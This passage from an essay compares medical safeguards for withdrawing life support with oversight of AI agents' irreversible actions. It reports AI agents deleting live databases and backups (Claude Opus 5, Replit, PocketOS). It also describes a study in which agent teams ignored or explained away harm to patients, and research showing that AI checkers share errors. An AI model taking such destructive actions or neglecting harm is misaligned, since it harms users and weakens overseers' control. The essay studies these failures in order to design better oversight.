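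Independence can therefore matter more than skill. An independent reviewer who missed half of all errors would let through 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percent, which is slightly better than the skilled reviewer whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's. The formula leaves out false alarms, which such a poor reviewer might raise often and even good reviewers raise sometimes. If two independent reviewers each wrongly object to 10 percent of sound actions, together they will block 19 percent.

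The calculation also assumes that both reviewers must approve. If approval from either is enough, two independent reviewers let through 19 percent of errors, nearly twice as many as one reviewer. A company that lets an AI agent ask a second checker after the first refuses will therefore catch fewer errors than if it had used only one.

Two doctors can make the same mistake because they use the same textbooks, look at the same scan or share a prejudice. In one of the studies that Abboud and colleagues reviewed, a patient's age predicted early withdrawal of life support more strongly than the severity of the injury did. If both doctors give up on older patients too quickly, a second opinion won't correct the mistake.

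### When one AI checks another

Companies can have a second AI model approve what an agent plans to do, which is cheaper and faster than asking a person. Researchers have recently measured how much such models' errors overlap, mostly by having them judge text.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compares nine AI judges on 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

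k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

Here k is the number of judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. If two reviewers each missed 10 percent of errors and their misses had this correlation, about 4.5 percent of errors would get past both.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) suggests that choosing a checker from another developer only partly solves this problem. Ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. On one dataset, the correlation between models' errors was 0.19 higher within a family than between families. If two unrelated models have a correlation of 0.2, adding 0.19 would raise the share of errors that both miss in the example from 2.8 to about 4.5 percent. A company should therefore avoid having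 a model checked by another from the same family, but should not assume that a checker from another developer is independent.

Better models may not help either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they are more accurate models. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer in more than 99 percent of such cases. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Neither result measures ρ, so neither can be put directly into the formula, but both suggest that models' errors are not independent.

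None of these researchers tested models that approve deletions or payments. A company could measure how strongly its own checkers' mistakes are correlated by planting known errors and counting how many both models miss.

Giving the checker different evidence can also make a second opinion more independent. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 deleted a live database. Another company's model would probably have approved the deletion if it had read only a note from the agent calling the database a test database. Even a second copy of Claude might have refused if it had connected to the database and found that customers had placed orders a minute earlier. The British rule that a reviewer must examine the patient has the same purpose. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes a similar safeguard for AI judges of factual claims. When the judges' agreement is likely to reflect a shared error, the system checks the claim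 against sources before accepting it.

### When a person sees the AI's answer first

A human reviewer does not share a model's training, so their errors should be less correlated. This advantage shrinks if she sees the model's answer before forming her own, because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is called automation bias. If an engineer and an agent would each miss 10 percent of errors, but she accepts the agent's answer without checking it half the time, together they will miss 5.5 percent, as in the example of the copying reviewer.

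The remedy is to have her record her own answers before she sees the agent's. Before revealing that the agent wants to delete a database, the software could show her the database and ask what it contains, who uses it and whether anyone still needs it. This takes longer than clicking a button, so it makes sense only for actions that are grave and hard to undo. Medicine does not fully follow this practice. British reviewers receive a note of the first team's prognosis and reasons, which they need to check the team's work, but they could examine the patient before reading it.

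In addition to general human oversight, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires a second opinion when AI systems identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a street camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

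Another weakness of the rule is that both people may start from the match the AI proposed, and the Act's preamble allows one of them to be the person operating the system. If they compare the same blurred image with the same suggested face, they could easily make the same mistake. Comparing the suspect's height or whereabouts with other records would give the second person some independent evidence.

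The Act originally set this rule to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for such high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest, so anyone planning to rely on the rule should check which date is now in force.

### AI as a second opinion in intensive care

Researchers in Amsterdam have built an AI system to support doctors deciding whether to withdraw treatment (Thoral, de Metz and colleagues, 2026, *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*). They invited 75 intensive-care doctors at two hospitals, and 36 completed the experiment. Each judged 25 invented cases, choosing whether to continue treatment, continue it for a one-week trial or withdraw it. The researchers used the answers to fit a statistical model with twelve criteria, of which the patient's age and values were among the most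 important.

A doctor enters a patient's details, and the system estimates what share of colleagues would make each choice. In one example, it estimates that only 9 percent would continue treatment. This could alert a doctor whose view is unusual. But the system predicts what other doctors would do, not what will happen to the patient. If the 36 doctors were all overly pessimistic about older people, its estimates would be too. Thoral and colleagues acknowledge that it may reinforce majority opinion. The invented cases also named no specific disease and described the patient at a single moment, whereas doctors at the bedside can watch how a patient responds over several days. The researchers have not yet shown that the system improves decisions about real patients.

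An AI that predicted recovery would address the medical question more directly, but it would have to learn from records that withdrawal has already distorted. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI may assist with these decisions, while doctors or courts keep final responsibility. It also warns that a model could make the self-fulfilling prophecy worse if the model predicts death, doctors withdraw treatment, the patient dies, and the developers then add that death to the training data as a correct prediction.

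Prince and colleagues suggest giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning more from patients who stayed on treatment despite a poor prognosis. This would help, but Elmer and colleagues point out that if patients who died after withdrawal are left out, those who remain are no longer representative. For example, a family may have insisted on continuing treatment because they saw signs of improvement. Prince and colleagues also think that a model should be at least more accurate than doctors before hospitals use it. To establish that, researchers would need to know what would have happened to the patients whose treatment stopped if it had continued.

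AI agents can create the same problem outside medicine. Suppose an agent deletes files it predicts nobody will need. Employees cannot open a deleted file, and many will not know it existed, so few complain. The company takes the lack of complaints as evidence that the agent chose well and lets it delete more.

A company can overrule the agent at random, which a hospital could hardly do with patients. It could secretly keep one in every twenty files that the agent wants to delete, and make them available if anyone looks for them over the next year. If people ask for 3 percent of the kept files, they probably needed about 3 percent of the deleted ones too. This would uncover even the mistakes that the agent and all its reviewers share.

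## Deciding when a committee, an institution or a court must approve

A second opinion can uncover a mistake about the patient's condition, but it does not settle who decides when the doctors still disagree, or when they agree but the patient's son objects. The first American judges to face this question disagreed. Those in New Jersey trusted a hospital committee, while those in Massachusetts trusted only judges. Several legal systems have since moved towards a compromise in which the people at the bedside decide ordinary cases, and cases with certain warning signs go to a higher authority.

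### A committee or a judge

The Supreme Court of New Jersey took the idea of an ethics committee from an article by Karen Teel, a paediatrician. Teel wrote that doctors were making ethical judgments they were sometimes ill-equipped to make, with little discussion and often without realising that they risked prosecution. She proposed that doctors, social workers, lawyers and theologians review such cases together, usually only as advisers.

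The justices most liked "the diffusion of professional responsibility for decision", which they compared to having several judges hear an appeal. A committee would bring more knowledge to the case and could screen out relatives or doctors with unworthy motives. It would also make doctors less afraid of the law. The justices believed Quinlan's doctors when they testified that this fear had not affected them, but thought it had strongly influenced the profession's standards.

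In the 1976 Quinlan case, the New Jersey Supreme Court decided against routinely requiring court approval to withdraw life support, because judges would be intruding on the doctors' field and the process would be "impossibly cumbersome". Anyone with a real dispute could still go to court.

The committee the justices ordered had a smaller job than the one Teel had in mind. It had to decide only whether Quinlan had any reasonable possibility of regaining awareness, a medical question that a theologian could not help answer. Nobody asked it to consider what she would have wanted. Outsiders might have been useful on that question, and a relative's bad motives would be most likely to show there. New Jersey officials later advised hospitals to set up "prognosis committees" of doctors. The justices were also relying on an institution that hardly existed, since a national survey published in 1983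 found ethics committees in only about 1 percent of American hospitals.

The Massachusetts case concerned Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old with a mental age of under three who lived in a state institution and had leukaemia. Chemotherapy offered a 30 to 50 percent chance of remission, typically lasting two to thirteen months, but it would make him very ill and he would not understand why. His only close relatives, two sisters, did not want to be involved. A judge decided against chemotherapy, and the state's highest court upheld the decision. According to Casebriefs' *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz*, the rule is that a person who has never had capacity need not receive lifesaving treatment.

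The judges' view of who should decide was more controversial. In their full opinion, published in 1977, they rejected New Jersey's approach and took "a dim view" of handing the decision to any committee. A judge could consider an ethics committee's advice, but questions of life and death required "detached but passionate investigation and decision", which they considered the work of courts.

Quinlan had a father whom everyone in the case regarded as sincere, whereas Saikewicz had no one to act for him, and the institution asking what to do was also his home. A court could appoint a guardian to speak for him, question the doctors under oath and publish its reasons, while a hospital committee could meet in private and do none of this. But a judge still has to rely on doctors for the prognosis, and many doctors understood the ruling to mean that they needed a court order before withholding treatment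 from any patient who lacked capacity. Arnold Relman, who edited the *New England Journal of Medicine*, attacked the ruling in 1978, arguing that it turned judges into physicians.

The same court retreated in 1980, in a case about Earle Spring, a man on dialysis. The judges said they had not meant to require a court order every time. They listed circumstances to consider, including whether the patient lived in a state institution, how clear the medical opinion was, how urgent the decision was, and whether the family agreed and was acting in good faith.

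### From every case to disputed cases in England

English judges began closer to the Massachusetts position. In 1993, the House of Lords allowed doctors to stop feeding Anthony Bland, but said that, for the time being, doctors should ask a court before doing the same with similar patients.

The judges had taken a similar view in an earlier case about sterilising a woman who could not consent. As Black recounts, Lord Brandon thought the law did not strictly require a court's approval for the operation, but that doctors would be wise to get it. Sterilisation was usually irreversible and took away a fundamental right, and many people cared deeply about that loss. Without a court, the decision was more likely to be wrong, or to be thought wrong, and someone might have an improper motive. A court's approval would also protect the doctors from later criticism and legal claims.

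Most of these reasons apply equally to an AI agent's irreversible actions, but protection from legal claims mainly benefits whoever is acting. A company that wants approval for that protection will seek it when it fears a lawsuit, which may not be when strangers face the greatest harm.

Sir Thomas Bingham, an appeal judge in Bland's case, expected that experience might eventually "obviate the need for application in every case". The UK Supreme Court agreed 25 years later, in the case of a man it called Mr Y.

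Mr Y was in his fifties when his heart stopped in June 2017, and he never regained consciousness. His doctor concluded that even if he woke he would be profoundly disabled, and a professor of neurological rehabilitation thought he would not improve. His wife and children believed he would not want to be kept alive. Everyone agreed the feeding should stop. On 1 November the hospital asked a judge to confirm that it did not need a court's approval, and nine days later she did. The Official Solicitor, a public lawyer who represents people without capacity, appealed. He argued that every patient like Mr Y needed somebody to represent them and obtain independent medical reports. The feeding continued, and Mr Y died of an infection on 22 December.

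Black and her colleagues heard the appeal anyway and ruled for the hospital. If doctors follow the Mental Capacity Act and professional guidance, and everyone agrees on what is best for the patient, they can stop the feeding without going to court. They should go to court if the decision is finely balanced, if doctors disagree or if somebody with an interest in the patient's welfare objects. In January 2020, guidance for the Court of Protection added another reason to go to court: a potential conflict of interest among those making the decision.

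Mr Y's case supports both sides. He spent his last seven weeks on feeding that his family and doctors believed was against his interests. But the Official Solicitor had meanwhile hired another expert, who concluded from the records that doctors would have needed to assess Mr Y for longer before they could reliably call his vegetative state permanent. So the agreement of a doctor, a professor and the family did not guarantee that the prognosis they relied on had been established. A longer assessment might not have changed the decision, because the first doctor expected a terrible outcome even if Mr Y woke up.

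A court can only decide a case that somebody brings, and the change of rule did little for patients whose cases nobody raised. JP and OQD, the two men who spent years on tube feeding at the same London hospital, were there both before and after the 2018 ruling.

### India's two boards

India also first sent these cases to judges. *Withdrawal of care at end of life*, by Timms and Govind (2026), explains that a 2011 ruling about a nurse named Aruna Shanbaug allowed withdrawal in very rare cases and under specific procedures, including approval by a High Court. In *Common Cause v. Union of India* (2018), five judges replaced that approval with review by two medical boards and a visit from a local magistrate, who had to authorise the withdrawal. Five judges simplified the process in 2023, and the hospital now only has to notify the magistrate. Each board has three doctors, according to palliativecare.in's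 *Supreme Court’s Verdict in Harish Rana v Union of India* (2026).

On 11 March 2026 the Supreme Court of India ruled in the case of Harish Rana, 32, who had been in a vegetative state since falling from a fourth floor in 2013. *The Right to Die with Dignity* (Mody, 2026) describes this as the first time the 2018 procedure, as modified, was applied in full.

Rana breathed without a ventilator and received food through a tube. In 2024 the Delhi High Court refused his family's request because stopping the tube would starve him, and the Supreme Court at first seemed inclined to agree. Supreme Court Observer's *In a first, Supreme Court gives green signal for passive euthanasia* reports that his parents applied again in October 2025 and the Supreme Court had the two boards examine him. Both found no hope of recovery. The judges then held that tube feeding is medical treatment, which doctors may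 stop like any other. They also said that a court need not always have the final say on a patient's welfare.

Doctors could not have answered this question themselves, however many boards they convened. But once a court has answered it, the next family should not have to ask it again. Bingham made much the same point about Bland, and it suggests that a case that raises a new question should go to a higher authority even if nobody disagrees about the answer.

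The judges waived a 30-day period for reconsideration because everyone agreed. They also gave orders for future cases, which lawweb.in's *Supreme Court Guidelines regarding Passive Euthanasia* (2026) reproduces. High Courts must instruct magistrates to accept the hospitals' notices. District medical officers must keep lists of qualified doctors for second boards and update them at least once a year. The need for these orders in 2026 suggests that hospitals in many districts could not easily have followed the procedure.

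The two boards also differ in their independence. In July 2026 the state of Maharashtra set out who sits on them in private hospitals. According to IANS's *Maha govt launches medical boards for passive euthanasia in private hospitals* (2026), the hospital's medical director, chief executive or superintendent chairs the first board, and the patient's own specialist is a member. This board knows the patient but is hardly detached. To compensate, the national rules require the district's chief medical officer to nominate a doctor to the second board and bar members of the first board from sitting on it.

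A family's agreement is less reassuring if they have run out of alternatives. In 2024, the judges in Rana's case noted the financial strain on his ageing parents and suggested that the state help with his medical expenses. Nothing indicates that money decided the matter for his parents. But *After Harish Rana's 'right to die', SC now hears a case* (Mohanty, 2026) describes a case now before the same court that seeks a national system of rehabilitation and insurance protection for people with brain injuries. Some families may agree to withdrawal partly because they have no such help.

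### What should send a case higher

These legal systems developed separately but ended up with similar triggers for involving a higher authority. Most of them translate readily to AI agents.

| Trigger | In medicine | For an AI agent's action |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Doctors differ, or a relative objects | Two reviewers differ, or somebody affected objects |
| Close balance | The benefits and burdens of treatment are nearly equal | The estimated chance that acting is right is near the threshold |
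| Conflict of interest | The surrogate will inherit | The approver gains if the action goes ahead |
| Nobody to speak for those affected | The patient has no family | The harm would fall on strangers whom nobody has consulted |
| A new question | No court has ruled on this kind of treatment | The company has never approved this kind of action |

Disagreement is the easiest trigger for review because people usually announce it themselves. But it works only if somebody is in a position to object. Saikewicz's sisters stayed out of his case, so a rule that sent only disputed cases to court would have given him no hearing. Agreement among AI agents can be even less reliable because models tend to share errors. A company should therefore not treat an action as undisputed just because several models approved it.

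A company can check for conflicts of interest and missing representatives before anyone forms an opinion about the action. Closely balanced cases are harder to identify because the person deciding has to notice them, and confidence is a poor guide, as the experts in Elmer and colleagues' study showed. It would be safer to set a range of estimates in advance for committee review. If the threshold for acting is 0.9, for instance, the company could send every case with an estimate between 0.8 and 0.97 to a committee, however sure the engineer feels.

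#### The cost of delay

Sending everything higher would be safest if reviews were free. Let q be the probability that a review prevents a mistake, after subtracting the harm that reviewers do by blocking sound decisions. Let H be the harm the mistake would cause and C the cost of the review, including the delay. A review is worthwhile when

**q × H > C**

Suppose a committee review costs $300 and a mistaken deletion would cost a company $20,000. If the committee would catch a mistake in one of every thousand ordinary deletions, each review prevents $20 in losses on average, far less than it costs. If two engineers have disagreed about a deletion, the chance of catching a mistake may be closer to one in twenty. The review then prevents $1,000 in losses on average, well above its cost.

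Now suppose the mistake would cost $500,000. Even if the chance of a mistake is only one in a thousand, a review saves $500 on average, which is more than it costs. So triggers are useful for moderately grave actions, but the gravest actions should go to a higher authority even if nothing seems wrong.

The people who suffer from a delay are rarely the ones who decide on it. The lawyers and judges did not have to live through the seven weeks of delay in Mr Y's case, or the five months between the Rana family's second application and the ruling. A committee therefore needs a deadline. If delay could do permanent harm, as in a cyberattack, the committee should approve a plan beforehand.

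### How well ethics committees work

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial that Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues published in 2003. They studied 551 intensive-care patients, at seven American hospitals, whose treatment had led to a conflict over values. The researchers offered an ethics consultation in about half of the cases and provided usual care in the rest. About the same proportion of patients died in each group. Among patients who died in hospital, those offered a consultation had spent about three fewer days there and 1.7 fewer days on a ventilator. When the researchers asked doctors, nurses, patients and surrogates about the consultations, 87 percent found them helpful.

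The consultations thus seem to have shortened the time some patients spent dying without increasing the number of deaths. The finding about length of stay is weaker than the finding about deaths, because it compares only patients who died, and a consultation could have affected which patients those were. A shorter stay also doesn't prove that the decision was what the patient would have wanted. The consultants only gave advice, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if they had the power to decide.

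In a later trial at a single hospital, William Andereck and colleagues (2014) tested ethics reviews for patients who had been in intensive care for at least five days, whether or not anyone had reported a conflict. The reviews did not clearly reduce length of stay or treatment among the 384 patients. The trial was small, but together with the earlier one it gives some support to the use of triggers, because advice seems to help more when there is a dispute to resolve.

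Committees also get little practice and seldom learn whether they were right, so they have few chances to improve. In a national survey published in 2007, Ellen Fox and colleagues found that 81 percent of American general hospitals had an ethics consultation service, but the typical service had handled only three cases in the previous year. Only 5 percent of the people doing the consultations had completed a fellowship or graduate programme in bioethics.

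### The Texas committees

Since 1999, Texas has let a hospital committee rule against the family in a dispute over treatment. If a doctor refuses to continue treatment that a surrogate wants, the hospital's ethics or medical committee reviews the refusal, and the doctor cannot be a member. Under the original law, the family got 48 hours' notice of the meeting. If the committee backed the doctor, the hospital had to continue treatment for ten days and help look for another hospital that would take the patient. After that, it could stop treatment, and the law shielded the staff from liability. A judge could allow more time only if another hospital was likely to take the patient, and could not review whether the committee was right.

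The law's defenders argue that doctors should not have to go on inflicting pain for no benefit, and that a formal process at least gives families a meeting and a period of notice. Robert Truog, an intensive-care doctor at Harvard, objected in 2007 that most committee members are hospital insiders and poorly placed to judge these cases. His objection is hard to answer, because members work with the doctor whose judgment they are reviewing, and their employer may be paying for the treatment.

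In October 2019 a committee at Cook Children's Medical Center in Fort Worth agreed with doctors who wanted to take a baby, Tinslee Lewis, off a ventilator against her mother's wishes. Her mother won court orders to keep the treatment going, and Tinslee went home in April 2022. Her going home does not prove that continuing treatment was right for her, since her doctors believed it was causing her pain. But if the hospital had acted on the committee's decision, nobody would have learned that she could go home.

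Since the Texas legislature changed the law in 2023, families get seven days' notice of the committee meeting, and treatment must continue for 25 days after the decision. The process applies only to patients who lack capacity, the committee may not judge a patient's quality of life, and hospitals must report to the state when they use the process. These changes give families more time and should produce better records, but the hospital's own committee still decides, whereas in England the same disagreement would go to a judge.

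### Spreading responsibility among AI agents

The New Jersey justices saw the diffusion of responsibility as a virtue. Psychologists use the same phrase for a failure in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents do this too.

The experiment compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the project among eight other agents. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. These goals were deliberately incompatible, so that the experiment could measure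 which one the agents gave up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the budget covered treatment for only 14, so any program that stayed within it would miss at least half of the cases.

Teams sacrificed patients more readily than single agents did. With a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models but only 1 and 5 points for the remaining two. In a second task, agents recommending news articles had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation. The Mythos preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models ranged from 12 to 17. A company therefore can't assume that a better model will make a safer team, or predict a team's behavior from tests of one agent.

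The researchers tried several remedies. The table shows results from the sepsis task across all five models. The first column of figures shows the gain in the share of cases caught, compared with an ordinary team. The second shows how much of that gain remains after accounting for whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain over an ordinary team | Gain left unexplained |
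|---|---|---|
| A single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| A team with a group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
| A team with a named safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| A team with a written safety specification | 15 points | 14 points |
| A team with both the lead and the specification | 32 points | 12 points |

Agents in ordinary teams tested the whole program less often than a single agent did. When they found harm to patients, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Most of the single agent's advantage disappears once these behaviours are taken into account. The safety lead, one of the eight agents, was responsible for the whole program and was allowed to change any part of it. The written specification seems to have worked differently, by making each agent more cautious about its own part.

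Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible did not reliably help either, and neither did requiring agents to report concerns to the manager. The last result matters for anyone who relies on triggers, because a rule about where to send concerns achieves nothing if nobody examines the whole system to find problems.

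The evidence is limited because Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and used another Claude model to classify the agents' actions. The link between behaviour and safety is a statistical association, and it was much weaker in the news task, where it held up consistently for only one model. But people can fail in the same way. The NHS body that paid for OQD's care did so when it relied on the hospital's own reviews.

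The New Jersey justices were partly right, though, because the judges on an appeal court share responsibility differently from these agents. Each judge hears the whole case and has to vote on the result, whereas each agent had only one part of the program and nobody in an ordinary team had to answer for the finished product. A committee is more likely to help if every member sees the full case and records a view by name, and if one person is responsible for checking that somebody has examined each serious risk. It will probably do worse if the lawyer considers only liability, the engineer only the software, and both assume a colleague is thinking about the patients.

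### Sign-off inside an AI company

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that in December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they must have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls, and they aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance. The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The promises build on a September accord with the White House, whose terms Basu (2026) summed up partly as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

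Suppose an agent at an AI company recommends deleting some old test results. A separate backup exists, nobody objects, and the engineer responsible has nothing to gain. None of the triggers applies, so the engineer's sign-off is enough.

Suppose the agent recommends publishing the weights of a new model. The product director has promised the model to customers by Friday. Two testers disagree about whether it would help someone make a pathogen, and the people who might die if it did have no one representing them. Almost every trigger applies, and the company could not take the weights back. The decision should need approval from outside the product team, and probably from outside the company.

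The internal safety team resembles a hospital's ethics committee. It knows the system well, but its members have the same employer as the people they are checking. One member should be responsible for the release as a whole, with access to all the test results and the power to refuse it. A human in this role is in a weaker position than the agent in the experiment, which had no career to protect. The company could give this person some job security by allowing only the board's independent committee to dismiss them.

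An outside auditor is more independent but may not see the decision in time. Auditors usually check whether a company has suitable standards and follows them, much as an inspector might check a hospital's records. An audit can reveal that a safety team approves everything, but only after the weights are public. None of the commitments Stan lists gives the auditor power to stop a release. A company could grant that power by contract for a short list of irreversible actions, whether or not a government should also have it.

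A company that hires and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one, or replace one that refuses approval too often. In India, an official outside the hospital nominates one of the second board's doctors from a standing list. AI companies could similarly let an outside body assign reviewers from a list of qualified people. The reviewers should have a fixed time to answer, and if they miss the deadline, the weights should stay unpublished while a second named person finds out why.

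## Carrying out the decision so that it can still be stopped

A committee or a judge approves an action based on the facts that day, but days may pass before anyone carries it out, and the patient or the database can change in the meantime. Doctors deal with this partly by deciding in stages and partly by examining the patient again just before they act.

### Time-limited trials of treatment

A family that is unsure about withdrawing a ventilator can agree with the doctors to a time-limited trial instead of stopping today or continuing indefinitely. They continue treatment for a fixed period and settle in advance which signs would count as improvement or decline. On the agreed date they meet again and decide what to do next. *Admission to intensive care* explains that predictions become more stable once doctors have watched a patient respond to treatment. Relatives who were overwhelmed on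 the first day also get time to think.

Chang, Neville and colleagues (2021) studied time-limited trials at three public hospitals in California in *Evaluation of Time-Limited Trials Among Critically Ill Patients With Advanced Medical Illnesses*. They trained intensive-care doctors, partly through practice meetings with actors, to offer these trials routinely to patients who seemed unlikely to benefit from aggressive treatment. They compared 96 patients treated after the training with 113 treated before it. Formal family meetings took place for 96 percent of patients after the training, up from 60 percent, and the median wait for the first meeting fell from 5.5 days to one. In the meetings researchers observed, doctors identified signs of improvement to watch for in 88 percent, up from 21 percent. The median stay in intensive care fell from 8.7 days to 7.4, while about 58 percent of patients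 died in hospital in both periods.

So treatment became shorter without a visible rise in deaths. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, and other things at the hospitals may have changed between the two periods. With about a hundred patients in each group, they could easily have missed a ten-point difference in mortality. They also excluded patients who could not communicate and had no surrogate, so the study provides no evidence about people with no one to attend the review.

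A trial has to last long enough to produce useful information. *When and for Whom Does Intensive Care Unit Admission Change the Prognosis* suggests one to four days for many patients with solid tumours and a poor outlook, and up to eight to twelve days for some with blood cancers. Even twelve days would be too short for some patients with severe brain injuries like those in the UPMC study.

Donaldson (2021), in *Harming patients by provision of intensive care treatment*, objects that a trial can itself do harm, because most patients find intensive care very unpleasant and those who die there lose the chance of a better death. This is a good reason not to offer a trial to every patient who has some chance of survival, however small. *Operational Ethics in the Cardiovascular Intensive Care Unit* raises the problem that staff may regard stopping mechanical heart support as failure. Staff who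 see stopping a treatment this way may let the agreed date pass and continue out of habit.

### The Kentucky organ procurement investigation

Some patients become organ donors after their life support is withdrawn and their hearts stop. The United States had 7,283 such donors in 2024, or 43 percent of all deceased donors, according to the national Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN, 2026). Between the family's decision and the withdrawal, an organ procurement organisation arranges tests, finds recipients and books surgeons. The patient is still alive during these preparations and may improve.

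In October 2021 a young man arrived unresponsive at a hospital in northern Kentucky after a drug overdose. According to a memo in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Documents for the Record* (2025), staff from Kentucky Organ Donor Affiliates, the local procurement organisation, first assessed him while he was receiving three sedatives. Two days later, his family decided to withdraw life support and agreed to donation.

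On 29 October, during a heart test, he thrashed about and his eyes followed what was happening. Staff sedated and paralysed him so that the test could continue. Hospital staff told the organisation's coordinator that this was euthanasia, and she recorded that they had been told it was not. That afternoon she noted that he was awake and wiggled his toes on command. Thirteen minutes later she recorded a plan to have nurses pause the sedation and assess him properly, but the organisation's records contain no further neurological assessment before he went to the operating room.

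There he shook his head and cried. A palliative care doctor had first met him about an hour before the attempt began. After about 45 minutes, she called the process "inhumane and unethical" and refused to take part. She told the family it would not go ahead, and he survived. Several people had raised the alarm before her, but the preparations stopped only after an objection from someone whose help was needed.

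The case became public in September 2024, when a congressional committee discussed a former employee's letter. OPTN sent the organisation questions and asked for records. The organisation replied with a single page and no records, and OPTN closed the case. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the part of the US Health Department that oversees transplants, had OPTN reopen the case and also reviewed the organisation's records itself.

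HRSA (2025) examined 351 cases in which the organisation had tried to arrange a donation but recovered no organs. It found concerning features in 103 (29 percent), including 73 patients whose neurological condition did not suit this kind of donation. At least 28 patients had no recorded time of death, which suggests that some may have left hospital alive. In 20 cases, staff failed to recognise high neurological function in a patient who had taken drugs. OPTN's own second review had found "no major concerns or patterns", although its reviewers did not finish 47 of the cases.

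HRSA looked only at attempts that ended without organs, so 29 percent is not the rate for all the organisation's patients. These cases also don't establish whether anyone who could have recovered died because a donation went ahead. The organisation is now part of Network for Hope, and ABC News' *US moves to shut a Kentucky organ donation group, citing safety failures* (2026) reports that the government began decertifying it in August 2026. Network for Hope says it strongly disagrees and will appeal.

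### The right to call a pause

In May 2025 HRSA ordered OPTN to write rules letting anyone involved pause a donation, and OPTN's board has since approved them. The patient's representative, a nurse, a surgeon or a contractor can call a pause if there is an unresolved disagreement about whether the patient still meets the hospital's criteria for withdrawing treatment. The procurement organisation must then suspend the process, stop allocating organs and bring everyone together, including the person who objected. Before the process can resume, every transplant programme that has accepted an organ must acknowledge that it knows about the pause.

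The hospital and the procurement organisation must also confirm at least every 12 hours, and again in the two hours before the planned withdrawal, that withdrawal is still appropriate. After the heart stops, surgeons must wait at least five minutes before recovering any organs, in case it restarts on its own.

HRSA had suggested automatic pauses when a patient shows signs of improvement. OPTN decided against them because an apparent change does not always indicate recovery. But a rule requiring a pause when a patient follows a command would have stopped the process in the 2021 case hours before the patient reached the operating room. A pause may delay or lose a transplant for someone who will die without one, though a sign as strong as following commands seems to justify that risk.

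Kentucky's own law makes it easier to stop. The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to organ donation safety* (2026) requires a pause if anyone involved or present reports a suspected change in the patient's neurological status, even if nobody has disagreed about it. Only a hospital physician can allow the process to resume. The law also forbids retaliation, which matters because another company fired the former employee two days after the 2024 hearing, following a complaint from the procurement organisation. Companies that use AI agents could copy this arrangement by letting many people stop an action but only a few restart it.

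### Rehearsing, undoing and delaying an agent's actions

Suppose an AI agent is moving a company to a new payroll system. It has to copy the records, pay the staff on Friday and eventually delete the old database.

Before deleting anything, the software can list every record that the deletion would remove and try the command on a copy. An engineer reading the list might notice 300 former employees whose records nobody has transferred. The trial run must not be able to reach the live database. In Wang and colleagues' reconstruction of the Replit incident, agents wiped live records just by running tests.

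A rehearsal also goes out of date. If the engineer approves the list at noon and somebody adds three records before midnight, she has not approved deleting those three. The software can compute a short code from the data she approved and compute it again just before the deletion. If the codes differ, it should stop and wait for her to approve the deletion again. Examining a patient within two hours before withdrawal serves the same purpose.

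The deletion can be made reversible for a while. The software first hides the old database and erases it only after a set period, during which an engineer can restore it. Anyone who still needs the data will notice it is missing while there is still time to recover it. The agent must not be able to shorten the period or erase the hidden copy. Otherwise a single call could remove the backup too, as happened at PocketOS.

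The period should be longer than the gap between uses of the data. If an accountant opens the old records once every 90 days and the company hides them on a random date, a 30-day period has only a one-in-three chance of including a day when the accountant needs them. A 100-day period would include one. Keeping data longer is a drawback when a person has asked the company to erase it, so this method does not suit every deletion.

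Wage payments and emails need a different safeguard, because no one can reliably take them back once sent. The agent can prepare Friday's payments on Wednesday and leave them in a queue where payroll staff can cancel them. The staff need clear notice, and the cancel button has to work without the agent's cooperation.

### Holding only what depends on the disputed step

Suppose the accountant objects to deleting the old database. Stopping the whole project would leave staff unpaid on Friday, even though paying them does not depend on the deletion. The software should hold the deletion and every later step that depends on it, such as cancelling the contract for the old server. It should also hold anything that would make the dispute pointless, such as switching off the old system's backups. Copying records and paying wages can continue.

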